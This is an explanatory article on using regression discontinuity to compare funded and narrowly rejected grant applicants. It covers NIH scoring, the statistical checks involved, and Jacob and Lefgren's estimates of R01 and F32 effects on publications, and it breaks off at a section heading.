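# Comparing funded and narrowly rejected grant applicants to estimate the effect of funding

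## The problem that near-miss comparisons solve

A near-miss comparison estimates how a grant, fellowship or scholarship affected its recipients. Evaluators compare the later work of narrow winners, whose scores were just high enough for funding, with that of near misses, whose scores fell just short. The score that separates the two groups is the cutoff, where an applicant's chance of funding jumps. The statistical form of the method is called regression discontinuity. Researchers have used it to study school programmes, criminal justice and science funding. Much of the evidence on science funding comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's funder of medical research.

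Researchers use near-miss comparisons because comparing all funded applicants with all rejected ones would give a misleading estimate of the effect of funding. Reviewers try to pick people who will do good work. If they have any skill at it, the funded applicants would outperform the rejected ones even without the money. Statisticians call this selection bias, a difference between two groups that comes from how people got into them.

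Several young programmes in AI safety, the field of research meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, face this problem. AI safety fellowships such as MATS pay people, often students or engineers changing fields, to do this research for a few months, usually under a mentor. Small grant funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund pay individuals for a period of independent research or study. Organisers can't tell from a list of former fellows who now work in the field how many are there because of the programme. People who apply already want to enter the field, selectors favour the promising ones, and some of those would have found a job or another fellowship anyway.

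### One applicant, two outcomes

Suppose the outcome of interest is the number of papers an applicant publishes over the next five years. She would publish Y₁ papers if she received the grant and Y₀ if she did not, so the effect of the grant on her is Y₁ − Y₀. An evaluator can observe Y₁ only if she is funded and Y₀ only if she is rejected. The unobserved number is the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same applicant under the other decision. No amount of data on her alone can reveal it, so the evaluator has to estimate it from other people's outcomes.

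Y₀ may reflect other funding, since a rejected applicant may find another funder, join a colleague's project or apply again. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007), a study of NIH applications from 1980 to 2000, stresses that its estimates compare a grant with the applicant's next best option. A small estimated effect can therefore mean that the money made little difference or that rejected applicants replaced it.

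With many applicants, the raw gap between winners and losers splits into two parts:

winners' average Y₁ − losers' average Y₀ = (winners' average Y₁ − winners' average Y₀) + (winners' average Y₀ − losers' average Y₀)

The first bracket is the effect of funding on the winners. The second is selection bias, the advantage the winners would have had even without a grant. A hypothetical round of eight applicants illustrates how large this bias can be. The funder can afford four grants, and a grant adds exactly two papers for anyone who gets it.

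| Rank in review | Papers without the grant (Y₀) | Papers with the grant (Y₁) | Funded? | Papers the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 | Yes | 14 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | Yes | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | Yes | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | No | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | No | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | No | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | No | 3 |

The winners average 11 papers and the losers 5, a gap of 6. Without grants the winners would still have averaged 9, so 4 of those 6 papers, two thirds of the gap, reflect ability that they brought with them. An evaluator who credited the grant with the whole gap would overstate its effect threefold. Applicants 4 and 5, on either side of the line, would have written six papers each without help, and the gap between them is 2, the true effect. (In a real round one such pair would prove little, since luck alone can separate two equally able people by several papers.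 A study needs many pairs.)

Selection bias can also cause an underestimate of the effect. A fund that prefers newcomers to people with established careers picks winners with a low Y₀, so a raw comparison may make a useful grant look worthless.

In real data, the gap between successful and unsuccessful applicants shrinks once evaluators account for earlier differences between them. Jacob and Lefgren studied the R01, the NIH's standard research grant, which averaged $1.7 million in their data. Successful applicants published 2.58 more papers over five years than unsuccessful ones. Controlling for the reviewers' score, the institute and the year reduced the gap to 1.61. Adding the applicants' backgrounds reduced it to 1.42, and adding their earlier publications and funding reduced it to 1.18, less than half the raw gap. For the F32, a fellowship for researchers just out of doctoral training,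 the gap in publications fell by less, from 0.83 to 0.65, but the gap in citations fell from about 39 to 5, too small to distinguish from zero. Because the bias varies with the programme and the outcome, evaluators can't correct a raw comparison by subtracting a standard amount.

This kind of adjustment accounts only for recorded differences between applicants. An applicant's drive or the promise of their idea may help them both win the grant and publish, but the records don't fully capture either. Jacob and Lefgren therefore treat their adjusted figures as upper bounds on the effect of funding.

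### From reviewers' scores to a budget line

Grant review produces some rejected applicants who can be compared with funded ones with much less adjustment. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) and *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from its allergy and infectious disease institute (NIAID), describe the agency's review procedure. At least three assigned reviewers read each application, write critiques and give it a preliminary score from 1 (highest impact) to 9. The panel generally discusses only the better-scoring half of its applications, and then every voting member privately gives each of these a whole-number score from 1 to 9. The final score is the average of those votes, rounded to one decimal place and multiplied by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes 13. R01 applications also get a percentile, which ranks them against other recent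 applications to the same panel.

Older studies use scores from an earlier NIH scale. Reviewers scored applications to two significant figures, such as 2.2, and the average was multiplied by 100 to give a priority score from 100 (best) to 500 (worst), according to *Referral & Review*, an archived page on the NIH process. Lower scores are better on both this scale and the newer one.

In the years that Jacob and Lefgren studied, each institute, or a unit within it, first paid for the continuing years of grants it had already made. It split the rest of its money among three rounds a year, typically 30, 30 and 40 per cent. Officials funded applications mostly in order of rank until the round's money ran out, and the score at that point was the cutoff. According to NIH (2025), about half of the institutes set such a cutoff, called a payline, though they sometimes passed over an application inside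 it or funded one outside it.

Suppose a panel of 20 gives an application an average of 3.0, which is a score of 30, and 30 is the worst score that gets funded. The applicant is a narrow winner. If two members had given a 4 instead of a 3, the average would have been 3.1 and the score 31, making her a near miss with the same talent, idea and laboratory. The NIH now describes review scores as "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". This imprecision makes it harder to pick the best science, but it helps researchers estimate the effect of funding, because something close to chance decides who gets the money near the cutoff.

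Applicants have little control over whether they land above the funding cutoff. They can write a stronger proposal, but they do not set their own scores, and nobody knows the cutoff until the reviewers have scored every application. In a school exam with a published pass mark, by contrast, a kind marker can find an extra point for a favourite pupil. Pupils just above the mark would then differ from those just below it.

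Evaluators can test whether funded and narrowly rejected applicants are similar by comparing their records from before the application, which the grant cannot have changed. When Jacob and Lefgren ran this test on R01s, they found a difference of about five and a half earlier publications where there should have been none. This is probably partly because their sample included applicants up to 200 points either side of the cutoff, a distance equal to half the length of the old scale. Applicants one point apart are nearly interchangeable, but comparing applicants 200 points apart requires assumptions about how score and output are related.

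The NIH is now dropping some of the practices that these comparisons rely on. Since January 2026 its institutes have stopped relying on paylines and weigh scores alongside factors such as career stage and geographic balance. In August the agency proposed telling applicants and NIH staff only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top quarter of scores), "competitive" (the next quarter) or not discussed. The change was still a proposal on 3 November, when the Open Research Funders Group raised concerns about it in *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*. Evaluators can still study decades of awards that largely followed scores. For newer awards, they would need access to the hidden scores, which the NIH would still calculate to sort applications, and would need to find a boundary at which the chance of funding still jumps. The line between the two upper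 categories might be one.

### Where the idea came from

According to Cook's history of the method, *Waiting for Life to Arrive*, the psychologist Donald Campbell invented the design in 1958. Two years later, Donald Thistlethwaite and Campbell published its first application, which tested whether merit awards improved students' later academic outcomes. A test score had determined who received an award, so they could look for a jump in outcomes at the qualifying score. In their title, they presented the design as an alternative to the "ex post facto experiment", in which researchers match recipients with similar non-recipients afterward and hope the matching accounts for everything that matters.

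Campbell eventually gave two reasons for trusting the result. First, the design resembles a randomised experiment close to the cutoff. For example, a child with an IQ of 140 hardly differs from one with an IQ of 139, even if only one of them gets into the class for gifted pupils. Second, farther from the cutoff, the trend among people who missed it can be used to forecast how those who cleared it would have done without the award. The difference between the winners' actual results and this forecast is an estimate of the award's effect.

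In a 1987 RAND report, *An evaluation of the NIH Research Career Development Award*, Carter, Winkler and Biddle used similar reasoning to compare successful and unsuccessful applicants for the award, allowing for each applicant's priority score. According to Jacob and Lefgren's summary, the award may have slightly raised later grant funding but did not appear to raise publication-based measures of productivity.

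Jacob and Lefgren agree with the idea behind the 1987 analysis by Carter and colleagues but criticize how it was carried out. The analysis offered no evidence that the NIH had followed the scores in making these awards. If officials had picked favourites, the winners would differ from the losers in ways the scores don't capture. The analysis also assumed that later output changes with the score along a straight line. If output instead climbs steeply among the very best-scored applicants and hardly at all among the rest, fitting a straight line can create a false effect of the award or hide a real one. The study also didn't cover the large research grants on which the NIH spends most of its research support.

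Twenty years later the NIH was still working out how to evaluate the same family of awards, and it commissioned Michie, Zhang and colleagues to advise. *Feasibility, Design and Planning Study for Evaluating the NIH Career Development Awards* (2007) found that analysis was the weakest part of earlier evaluations, most of which reported only counts, percentages or differences in averages. The advisers then considered several comparison groups. Holders of other NIH grants had never applied for a career award and might have wanted different careers. Colleagues in the winners' departments might also have wanted different careers, and some would not have been eligible. Another option was to start with people who had achieved the programme's goals and check whether they had held an award, but that requires a complete list of such people. The advisers settled on unsuccessful applicants, who had wanted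 the same award, met the same rules and faced the same reviewers, and whose scores the NIH had on file.

Removing applicants from a good comparison group can bias it. Michie and colleagues proposed to exclude any unsuccessful applicant who won a career award in another year, so as not to count funded people as unfunded. They conceded that this would add some selection bias but judged the amount small. It may not be small, since only 591 of the 1,118 unsuccessful applicants in the 1995 and 1996 rounds had never won an award. The excluded applicants are probably stronger than those who remain, so removing them would exaggerate the effect of the awards.

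Evaluators have three main ways to estimate the missing Y₀. In a near-miss comparison, they compare applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. In a matched comparison, they pair funded people with unfunded people who have similar recorded traits, such as age, field and past publications. In a random draw, the funder picks winners by lot from a pool of acceptable applicants, so only chance separates winners from losers. A draw gives the least biased estimate, but the funder must give up some control over whom it funds before it has any results. A near-miss comparison can use decisions the funder made years ago without an evaluation in mind, as long as the scores still exist.

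## How a funding cutoff yields an estimate

A near-miss comparison requires every applicant's score, the cutoff that applied, a record of who was funded, and a measure of what each applicant did afterward. The score, which methodologists call the running variable, wholly or partly determines who is funded. Records from before the application help check the result.

### Pooling competitions and reading the jump

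A single competition seldom has many applicants close to its cutoff, so evaluators usually combine several competitions. At the NIH, for example, lower scores are better. If the worst funded score was 30 in one round and 24 in another, an applicant who scored 31 in the first and one who scored 25 in the second both missed by one point. The evaluator subtracts each round's cutoff from its scores and reverses the sign so that higher numbers are better, which places both applicants at −1.

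If a funder used the same cutoff every year, some other benefit might begin at that score, and nobody could separate its effect from the grant's. Jacob and Lefgren could draw on dozens of NIH cutoffs, which makes this less of a worry. The pooled result is an average over all the cutoffs, and *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2023) shows that a competition counts for more in that average when more of its applicants scored near its cutoff.

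Suppose the pooled data look like this. The numbers are invented, each column covers the same number of applicants, and the papers are those published in the five years after applying.

| Points from the cutoff | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average papers | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Share funded | 20% | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Applicants at or above the cutoff published 5.9 papers on average, and those below it published 4.6. This gap of 1.3 papers overstates the effect of being above the cutoff, because applicants with higher scores publish more anyway. On both sides of the cutoff, each extra point is associated with 0.2 more papers. The evaluator therefore fits one straight line to the applicants below the cutoff and another to those at or above it, then extends both lines to the cutoff. There, the first line predicts 5.0 papers and the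 second predicts 5.7, so the jump is 0.7 papers.

One equation produces both lines:

Yᵢ = α + τTᵢ + βXᵢ + δTᵢXᵢ + εᵢ, for applicants with −h ≤ Xᵢ ≤ h

Yᵢ is the outcome for applicant i, here the number of papers. Xᵢ is the applicant's distance from the cutoff in points, and Tᵢ is 1 at or above the cutoff and 0 below it. The lower line reaches the cutoff at α and has slope β. The upper line has slope β + δ, so the two need not be parallel. τ is the jump at the cutoff. εᵢ is everything else that affects the applicant's output, and h is the maximum distance from the cutoff at which the evaluator includes applicants. In the invented data α is 5.0, β is 0.2, δ is 0 and τ is 0.7.

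The slopes can make a large difference. *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) analyzes applications to the Research Council of Norway that fell within 1.5 grades of a cutoff. Applicants above the cutoff were 38 percentage points more likely to win funding than those below it. Once the analysis allowed for the applicants' grades, the jump at the cutoff was only 23 points.

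To interpret τ as the effect of crossing the cutoff, the evaluator must assume that the averages of the two potential outcomes, Y₀ without the grant and Y₁ with it, do not jump at the cutoff. Each average may still rise or fall with the score. Under this assumption, applicants just below the cutoff show how those just above it would have done without the grant. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, a review of the methods literature, call this the continuity framework. They also describe a stricter alternative, local randomisation, which assumes that within some small window the scores are as good as random and do not themselves affect later output. The evaluator can then compare the average output of funded and rejected applicants within that window, without fitting lines.

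### How far from the cutoff to look

Methodologists call the distance h the bandwidth. With a small h, the evaluator compares very similar people, but so few of them that chance can strongly affect the estimate. A larger h includes more people, but they differ more, so a straight line may fit them poorly. For example, if the best-scored applicants make the winners' line too steep, its value at the cutoff will be too low, and the evaluator will underestimate the grant's effect.

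An evaluator who tries twenty bandwidths can also report whichever gives the most flattering estimate. Cattaneo and Titiunik therefore recommend calculating h from the data with a formula. The usual formula minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, which combines the error from a badly fitting line with the error from having few people. Evaluators also commonly give more weight to applicants near the cutoff. Under the standard "triangular" scheme, an applicant at the cutoff has full weight, one halfway to the edge of the window has half, and one at the edge has none.

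Replacing the straight lines with complex curves fitted to every applicant is a poor solution to the problem. Such curves tend to be erratic at the ends of their data, and the curves on both sides end at the cutoff. The review's default is a straight line near the cutoff, though a gentle curve is sometimes reasonable.

Even a well-chosen bandwidth leaves some error from the fit, and ordinary margins of error ignore it. By the review's rough calculation, an interval that should contain the true effect 95 per cent of the time may contain it only about 80 per cent of the time. The corrected version is

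(τ̂ − B̂) ± 1.96 × √(V̂ + Ŵ)

where τ̂ is the estimated jump, B̂ is an estimate of the error from the imperfect fit, V̂ is the usual sampling variance and Ŵ is extra variance to reflect the fact that B̂ is itself an estimate. The interval shifts, and it usually widens. A study that reports only the ordinary interval may be claiming more certainty than it has.

### When the cutoff only changes the odds

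In a sharp design, everyone at or above the cutoff receives the grant and nobody below it does. The jump τ is then the average effect of the grant for applicants at the cutoff. Few grant programmes fit this design, because officials make exceptions and some winners turn the money down. In a fuzzy design, crossing the cutoff raises the chance of funding, but not from 0 to 100 per cent. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik analyse a mild case, a Colombian scholarship scheme in which no student on the ineligible side of the poverty cutoff received money, but only about 60 per cent of those just on the eligible side did.

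In the invented data the share funded leaps from 20 to 90 per cent. This jump of 70 percentage points is the first stage. The jump of 0.7 papers is an average over everyone near the cutoff, including people whose funding the cutoff did not change, so it understates what a grant does for someone who gets one because of her score. Dividing by the first stage corrects for this:

effect of funding = jump in outcome ÷ jump in chance of funding = (5.7 − 5.0) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1.0 paper

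In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants right at the cutoff, 20 would win a grant whether they landed just above or just below it, perhaps because an official is determined to back them. Ten would go without either way. The other 70 would win only if they landed above the cutoff. If moving all 100 from just below to just above yielded 70 more papers, that would be one paper for each of the 70 people whose funding changed. Methodologists call these 70 the compliers, although applicants mostly have no say in whether they are funded.

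Besides continuity, the division requires that the first stage be well away from zero and that crossing the cutoff affect output only through the grant. The last condition could fail if a good score helped applicants by itself, for example if unfunded applicants could show it to another funder. Suppose scoring above the cutoff added 0.14 papers to every applicant's output, with or without a grant. The grant would then account for only 0.56 of the 0.7-paper increase at the cutoff. Dividing by the first stage, also 0.7, would give a true effect of 0.8 papers, not 1.0.

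The method also assumes that no applicant would be funded just below the cutoff but rejected just above it. This could happen if an official funded an applicant out of sympathy for a narrow miss, but would not have funded her had she scored a point better. Such cases are probably rare. If there were many, these applicants' losses of funding would offset other applicants' gains in both the numerator and the denominator, and the estimate would no longer be an average effect for any recognisable group.

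Dividing by a small first stage also magnifies errors. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025), a guide written for the medical journal JAMA, gives an example with 156,028 emergency patients. Doctors were much more likely to order a scan using contrast dye when a blood test passed a cutoff, though they did not always follow the rule. The estimated effect of passing the cutoff on a later measure of kidney function was −0.1 units, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.2 to 1.1. The estimated effect of the scan itself was −0.4 units, with an interval from −4.9 to 4.0, almost four times as wide. In Norway, where the first stage was about 22 percentage points in the fullest analyses, dividing by it multiplies any error in the outcome jump by about four and a half.

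Evaluators should therefore check the first stage before anything else. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest doing the division only if the first stage's F-statistic, which measures how clearly the jump stands out from noise, is at least 20. A common threshold elsewhere in economics is 10, which they think is probably too low here. If the first stage is weaker, they advise reporting only the effect of crossing the cutoff (0.7 papers in the invented case), not an effect of the grant.

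The division gives a local effect, which applies only to applicants near the cutoff whose funding depended on which side they landed. It doesn't cover the strongest or weakest applicants, or those whom officials would have funded anyway. Officials who make good exceptions may be funding the people who benefit most, and the estimate would miss that benefit.

The estimate also depends on how a study defines "funded." Jacob and Lefgren count an R01 applicant as funded if the same proposal eventually won money, including after a revision. An applicant who would revise and win after a rejection therefore counts as funded whichever side of the cutoff her first score falls on, so she does not affect the estimate. It reflects only applicants who, if rejected, would not resubmit or would be rejected again. Jacob and Lefgren suspect that the grant's effect on these applicants is somewhat smaller than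 its effect on everyone near the cutoff.

### What the checks can reveal

No check can prove the continuity assumption, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observes. But if applicants just above and just below the cutoff differ in ways the grant can't explain, the evaluator has reason to doubt the result.

The simplest check is to count applicants at each score. The numbers should change gradually through the cutoff. Unusually many applicants just above it and unusually few just below would suggest that someone had manipulated the scores, bringing selection bias back into the comparison.

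Bunching can be hard to interpret. Cattaneo and colleagues reanalyse data from a Canadian university that put students on probation when their grade average fell below a threshold. There were 208 students exactly at the threshold, who escaped probation, and 67 students one hundredth of a grade point below it. The difference may reflect generous marking, but the counts are also uneven further below the threshold, with 122 students two hundredths below and 47 three hundredths below. A formal test that smooths over this unevenness found a gap of a size that chance alone would produce about 8 per cent of the time, which is a reason for caution but not proof of tampering.

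Evaluators also look for jumps in traits that people had before the decision, such as age, career stage or institution, by running the same calculation with each trait as the outcome. In the emergency study, patients above the blood-test cutoff were about ten years older than those below it across the full sample, but the gap was much smaller near the cutoff. A clear jump in a prior trait means that the two groups were not interchangeable or that the lines fit badly. When evaluators check many traits, though, one may jump by chance. In the Canadian data, students who went on probation had attempted 0.08 more credits in their first year, when the average was 4.43. That difference was too consistent to attribute to chance but perhaps too small to matter.

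Passing this check means little when the sample is small, because even a large difference could go undetected. Cattaneo and Titiunik mention a stricter version in their review, in which researchers presume that the groups differ and accept that they are alike only if the data rule out a difference large enough to matter.

Work published before the application should be checked separately, because it is usually the best predictor of work published after it. The grant's estimated "effect" on this earlier work should be close to zero. If earlier papers in the invented data also jumped at the cutoff, by 0.35, dividing by the first stage would give a false effect of half a paper. If the groups would have stayed that far apart without the grant, half of the apparent one-paper benefit is not due to funding. The check assumes that scores are related to past output in much the same way as to future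 output.

Cattaneo and colleagues warn against repairing such a failure by adjusting for the earlier papers. Adjustment can make a sound comparison more precise, but groups that differ in recorded ways near the cutoff may well differ in unrecorded ways too. A better response is to try a narrower window. If the false effect disappears, the line was probably a poor fit for applicants far from the cutoff. If it persists right up to the cutoff, the groups may not be comparable.

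The main estimate should also stay similar when the window changes moderately. An effect that shrinks steadily as h gets smaller may come from the shape of the line, although estimates from small windows are also noisier. Evaluators sometimes remove the few applicants closest to the cutoff, since those are the ones a reviewer could most easily have nudged across. If the effect vanishes without them, it depended on a handful of people. Evaluators can also test a false cutoff, for instance five points higher, by looking for a jump in output among people who all cleared the real one. Finding several such jumps would suggest that output varies unevenly with score and that the jump at the true cutoff may not be due to funding.

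A graph can show much of this. Following guides by Imbens and Lemieux (2008) and Lee and Lemieux (2010), Adda and colleagues plot the chance of funding, later outcomes and applicants' prior traits against the score. The chance of funding and the outcome should jump at the cutoff, but the traits should not. Such graphs only supplement the estimate, because grouping the scores differently can change what readers think they see.

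### Coarse scores, ranks and cutoffs set after scoring

The methods above were designed for scores so fine that no two people share one. Grant scores are coarser: the final NIH score is a whole number from 10 to 90, and many applicants share each one. Adding applicants at the same few scores helps less than it seems to, because the fitted line depends on the average at each score. Cattaneo and colleagues put the effective sample size at roughly the number of distinct scores. For example, the 40,582 Canadian students had only 429 different grade averages.

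Coarse scores also leave a gap next to the cutoff. In the invented data nobody scored between −1 and 0, so the figure of 5.0 papers just below the cutoff comes from extending a line past the last real observation, 4.8. An evaluator who preferred local randomisation would treat people at −1 and 0 as interchangeable and compare 4.8 directly with 5.7. The jump would then be 0.9, and the estimated effect of funding would be about 1.3 papers instead of the 1.0 estimated with the lines. More data at those scores could not show which estimate is right, because that depends on whether one point on the scale reflects a real difference in promise.

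Local randomisation has the advantage of needing only two distinct scores, one on each side of the threshold. In the Canadian data, the choice of method made little difference. The estimated effect of probation on the next term's grades was 0.22 points using lines fitted to the individual students, 0.25 using lines fitted to the 429 averages, and 0.23 using a plain comparison of the 275 students nearest the threshold.

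When the official grade is too coarse, researchers can sometimes use a finer score from the files. Reviewers for the Norwegian research council discuss each application and agree on a whole-number grade, so Adda and colleagues instead used the average of the reviewers' individual grades. That average was probably closer to the fuller information behind the final ranking, but officials were not looking at it, which may be part of why the first stage was modest.

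Some funders keep only a ranked list, which omits the distances between applicants. The last person funded and the first rejected may have been nearly tied or far apart. Ranks also mean different things in different competitions. One place below the cutoff is a step of 5 percentiles in a field of 20 and half a percentile in a field of 200, yet pooling by rank treats the two as equal. Fort, Ichino and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of pooling in *Multi-Cutoff RD Designs with Observations Located at Each Cutoff* and found that ranks gave biased and imprecise estimates unless each competition was extremely large.

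Since the cutoff usually emerges only after scoring, evaluators often have to reconstruct it. Jacob and Lefgren used the score of the last application that would have won if officials had funded strictly in order of score. If a unit made 12 awards, its cutoff is the twelfth-best score, even if one award went to the applicant in fifteenth place. They treated all applications as equally expensive because the NIH files did not record how much the unfunded applicants had asked for. Adda and colleagues lacked full records of which panel had judged each application, so they grouped applications by programme and year. They set the cutoff at the 15th percentile of the funded applications' grades so that a few exceptions would not lower it. Some funded applications necessarily fall below such a cutoff, which weakens the first stage.

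Fort and colleagues analyze a subtler problem, which arises when the cutoff is set at the last winner's score. Every competition then has a winner exactly at the cutoff. Pooling 50 competitions puts 50 people there, which may make the bunching check fail even though nobody tampered with anything, and can also make the estimate wrong.

Suppose a grant has no effect, and the pool contains two competitions. Applicants near the cutoff average 10 papers in the large competition and 4 in the small one, whether they win or lose. Below the cutoff, the window includes four applicants from the large competition and one from the small one, who average (4 × 10 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 8.8 papers. Above the cutoff, it includes the same numbers plus the last winner from each competition, making five and two, who average (5 × 10 + 2 × 4) ÷ 7, or about 8.3 papers. The grant appears to reduce winners' output by about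 half a paper because the extra winners give the small competition a larger share of the applicants above the cutoff than below it.

The error arises only when competitions differ in both size and typical output, and it shrinks as competitions get larger. Fort and colleagues recommend removing it by comparing people within each competition and then averaging the results, which amounts to giving each competition its own α in the equation. In the example, this compares 10 with 10 and 4 with 4, and the false effect disappears. Competitions with only winners or only losers inside the window drop out because they contain no comparison. This method often improves precision too, and by their calculation it always does when differences between competitions make up more than an eighth of the unexplained variation in output.

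The Norwegian study suggests how much pooling applications from different years can matter. In the preferred analysis, which pooled all years, a grant added an estimated 5.1 articles. Giving each year its own baseline cut the estimate to 1.2, with a margin of error of nearly 4 either way. Neither estimate is precise, but the larger one may partly reflect differences between years.

Candidates who decline offers also complicate the comparison. When a funder works down its list until every place is taken, the last person funded must have accepted, but some of the people ranked near her would have refused. Fort and colleagues cite de Chaisemartin and Behaghel (2020), who recommend dropping the person at the cutoff for this reason. Dropping her does not reliably fix the weighting, so an evaluator may also need to give each competition its own baseline. Pop-Eleches and Urquiola did both in a 2013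 study of admission to selective high schools in Romania.

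## Results at the NIH funding cutoff

Jacob and Lefgren studied every application from 1980 to 2000 for two NIH awards, the R01 and the F32. The R01 lasts up to five years and can be renewed. The F32 is a fellowship of up to three years and is often a new PhD's main or only support. They released an analysis of both awards in 2007 and published a separate article on each in 2011, with nearly the same main findings. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) again estimated that an F32 led to about one extra publication in five years, a rise of 20 per cent. Győrffy, Herman and Szabó (2020) cite the R01 article as finding about 1.2 extra publications per $1.7 million grant, only 0.2 of them with the applicant as first author. The more detailed figures below come from the 2007 analysis.

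### Matching applicants to their papers

NIH files recorded who applied, how they scored and who was funded, but not what they went on to publish. Jacob and Lefgren looked for applicants' publications in a database of journal articles that listed authors only by surname and initials. A search for J. Smith would have returned papers by many people, since 1,662 Smiths applied to the NIH in those years. They therefore kept only applicants whose surname belonged to ten or fewer applicants, which left a little under half of the applications. They also excluded papers with the wrong middle initial and papers in fields where the applicant was unlikely to have published, such as poetry for a biochemist.

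Some papers were still matched to the wrong person. In a hand check of F32 winners, about 5 per cent of people with a unique surname were credited with at least one paper that wasn't theirs, compared with roughly half of those who shared a surname with nine other applicants. The average error was small, about 0.12 papers a year.

Papers by an applicant's namesakes, other researchers with the same name, add noise but don't bias the estimated number of extra papers, because namesakes are as common just above the cutoff as just below it. They also inflate the baseline, which makes a given gain look smaller in percentage terms, so Jacob and Lefgren subtracted the expected number of false matches from the baseline. Yes-or-no outcomes needed a different correction. An applicant whose namesake has published appears to have published even if she hasn't, so a grant's effect can't be detected if it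 moves her from no papers to one.

The R01 sample also excludes 18,832 applications that reviewers thought too weak to score, and 5,089 from institutes and years in which officials had often departed from the scores. The R01 results therefore describe institutes and years in which officials mostly followed the scores. The final samples contain 54,742 R01 applications from 18,135 researchers, and 13,462 F32 applications.

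### Rejected applicants who tried again

In any one round, R01 funding closely followed the scores. Only 4 per cent of applicants who met the cutoff went without a grant, and only 8 per cent of those who missed it got one. But applicants who missed the cutoff could revise and resubmit, and Jacob and Lefgren write that 24 per cent of them eventually got funding for the same project.

Their own tables point to a figure about twice as high. The table of R01 results puts it at 48 per cent, and only something close to that fits the sample as a whole, in which 51 per cent of applications won at the first attempt and 72 per cent won in the end. (The lower figure may include applicants who scored too far from the cutoff to enter the main sample.)

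Among rejected applicants, near misses were the most likely to win an R01 later. So while the chance of winning one immediately fell steeply at the cutoff, the chance of ever winning one fell by only 16 percentage points. That chance then kept declining gradually as scores got worse. Dividing the estimated change in an outcome by this 16-point first stage would multiply any error in that estimate by about six.

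To get a more precise estimate, Jacob and Lefgren also used the bend in this pattern at the cutoff. A slightly worse score hardly changed the chance of a grant for applicants on the winning side, but lowered it for those on the losing side. If grants raise output, then output should fall faster with worsening scores on the losing side. This method uses more applicants, but it requires a stronger assumption, that the underlying link between score and talent does not also bend near the cutoff.

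Few F32 applicants resubmitted. The cutoff separated funded from unfunded applicants imperfectly mainly because 26 per cent of those on the winning side never took up a fellowship, some because they had found another job. Being on the winning side still raised the probability of funding by 34 percentage points, twice the increase for the R01.

### One more paper

The estimates for the five years after application were as follows.

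| | F32 fellowship | R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Average papers by unsuccessful applicants | 4.6 | 14.5 |
| Extra papers, comparing all winners and losers with adjustment for score and background | 0.65 | 1.18 |
| Extra papers, regression discontinuity | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 95 per cent interval for the regression discontinuity | 0.06 to 1.66 | −1.07 to 2.77 |
| Regression discontinuity estimate as a share of the average | 19% | 6% |

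The F32 and the R01 added nearly the same number of papers, but the F32's gain was about three times as large in proportion because new PhDs publish far less than heads of laboratories. Jacob and Lefgren put the R01's effect at 7 per cent, which is about one paper on a base of about 14. They say that an F32 raised output from 4.6 papers to about 5.3, "or roughly 20 percent", but that rise is about 15 per cent and comes from the adjusted comparison. The 20 per cent matches the regression discontinuity estimate of 0.86 papers on a base of 4.56. Given that estimate's margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 36 per cent.

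The F32 result held up fairly well under other ways of fitting the data. Every version gave a positive effect, from 0.66 to 1.91 papers, although the most flexible ones were too imprecise to rule out zero. One mild doubt is that fellows who won because of the cutoff had published about half a paper more than their rivals before they applied, though chance might explain the difference. The main estimate adjusts for earlier papers. Without any adjustment for the applicants' backgrounds, it was 1.26 papers.

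In the adjusted comparison, fellows were 11 per cent more likely to publish anything and 23 per cent more likely to publish at least five papers. This suggests that the fellowship both kept some people in research who would otherwise have left and helped committed researchers publish a little more. When Jacob and Lefgren allowed for unrecorded differences between fellows and rejected applicants, those figures dropped to 4 and 18 per cent, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The gain in papers seemed to last into years six to ten. They found no sign that fellows went on to receive more NIH money, but Heggeness and colleagues, in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career in Federally Funded Biomedical Research*, found that fellows who had applied from 1996 to 2008 were more likely to receive later NIH awards.

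The R01 result is less certain than it looks in the table. In the check on past output, applicants who won because of the cutoff had unexpectedly published five and a half fewer papers over the previous decade than those who lost. The estimated effect of the grant is a loss of 2.3 papers without adjustment for background and earlier output, and a gain of 0.85 with it. Jacob and Lefgren conclude that the cutoff estimate is probably too low and the adjusted comparison too high, so the true effect lies between them.

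That would place the effect between 0.85 and 1.18 papers. This range ignores the uncertainty in both numbers and relies on the kind of repair that Cattaneo and colleagues warn against. When Jacob and Lefgren fitted a separate curve on each side of the cutoff, they estimated an effect of 1.1 papers, with an interval from about −5.6 to 7.8, which is too wide to be of much use.

The evidence for a small R01 effect therefore comes mostly from the adjusted comparison of all winners with all losers. Its estimate of 1.18 papers is probably too high, and even the top of its margin of error is only about a tenth of the baseline. Some applicants may benefit more than the average. In the same comparison, an R01 brought applicants under 45 about 78 extra citations over five years, and older applicants about 15. This difference would matter to funders who favour younger scientists if it is real, but Jacob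 and Lefgren compared many subgroups, so a few gaps like this could arise by chance.

### Did the losers find other money?

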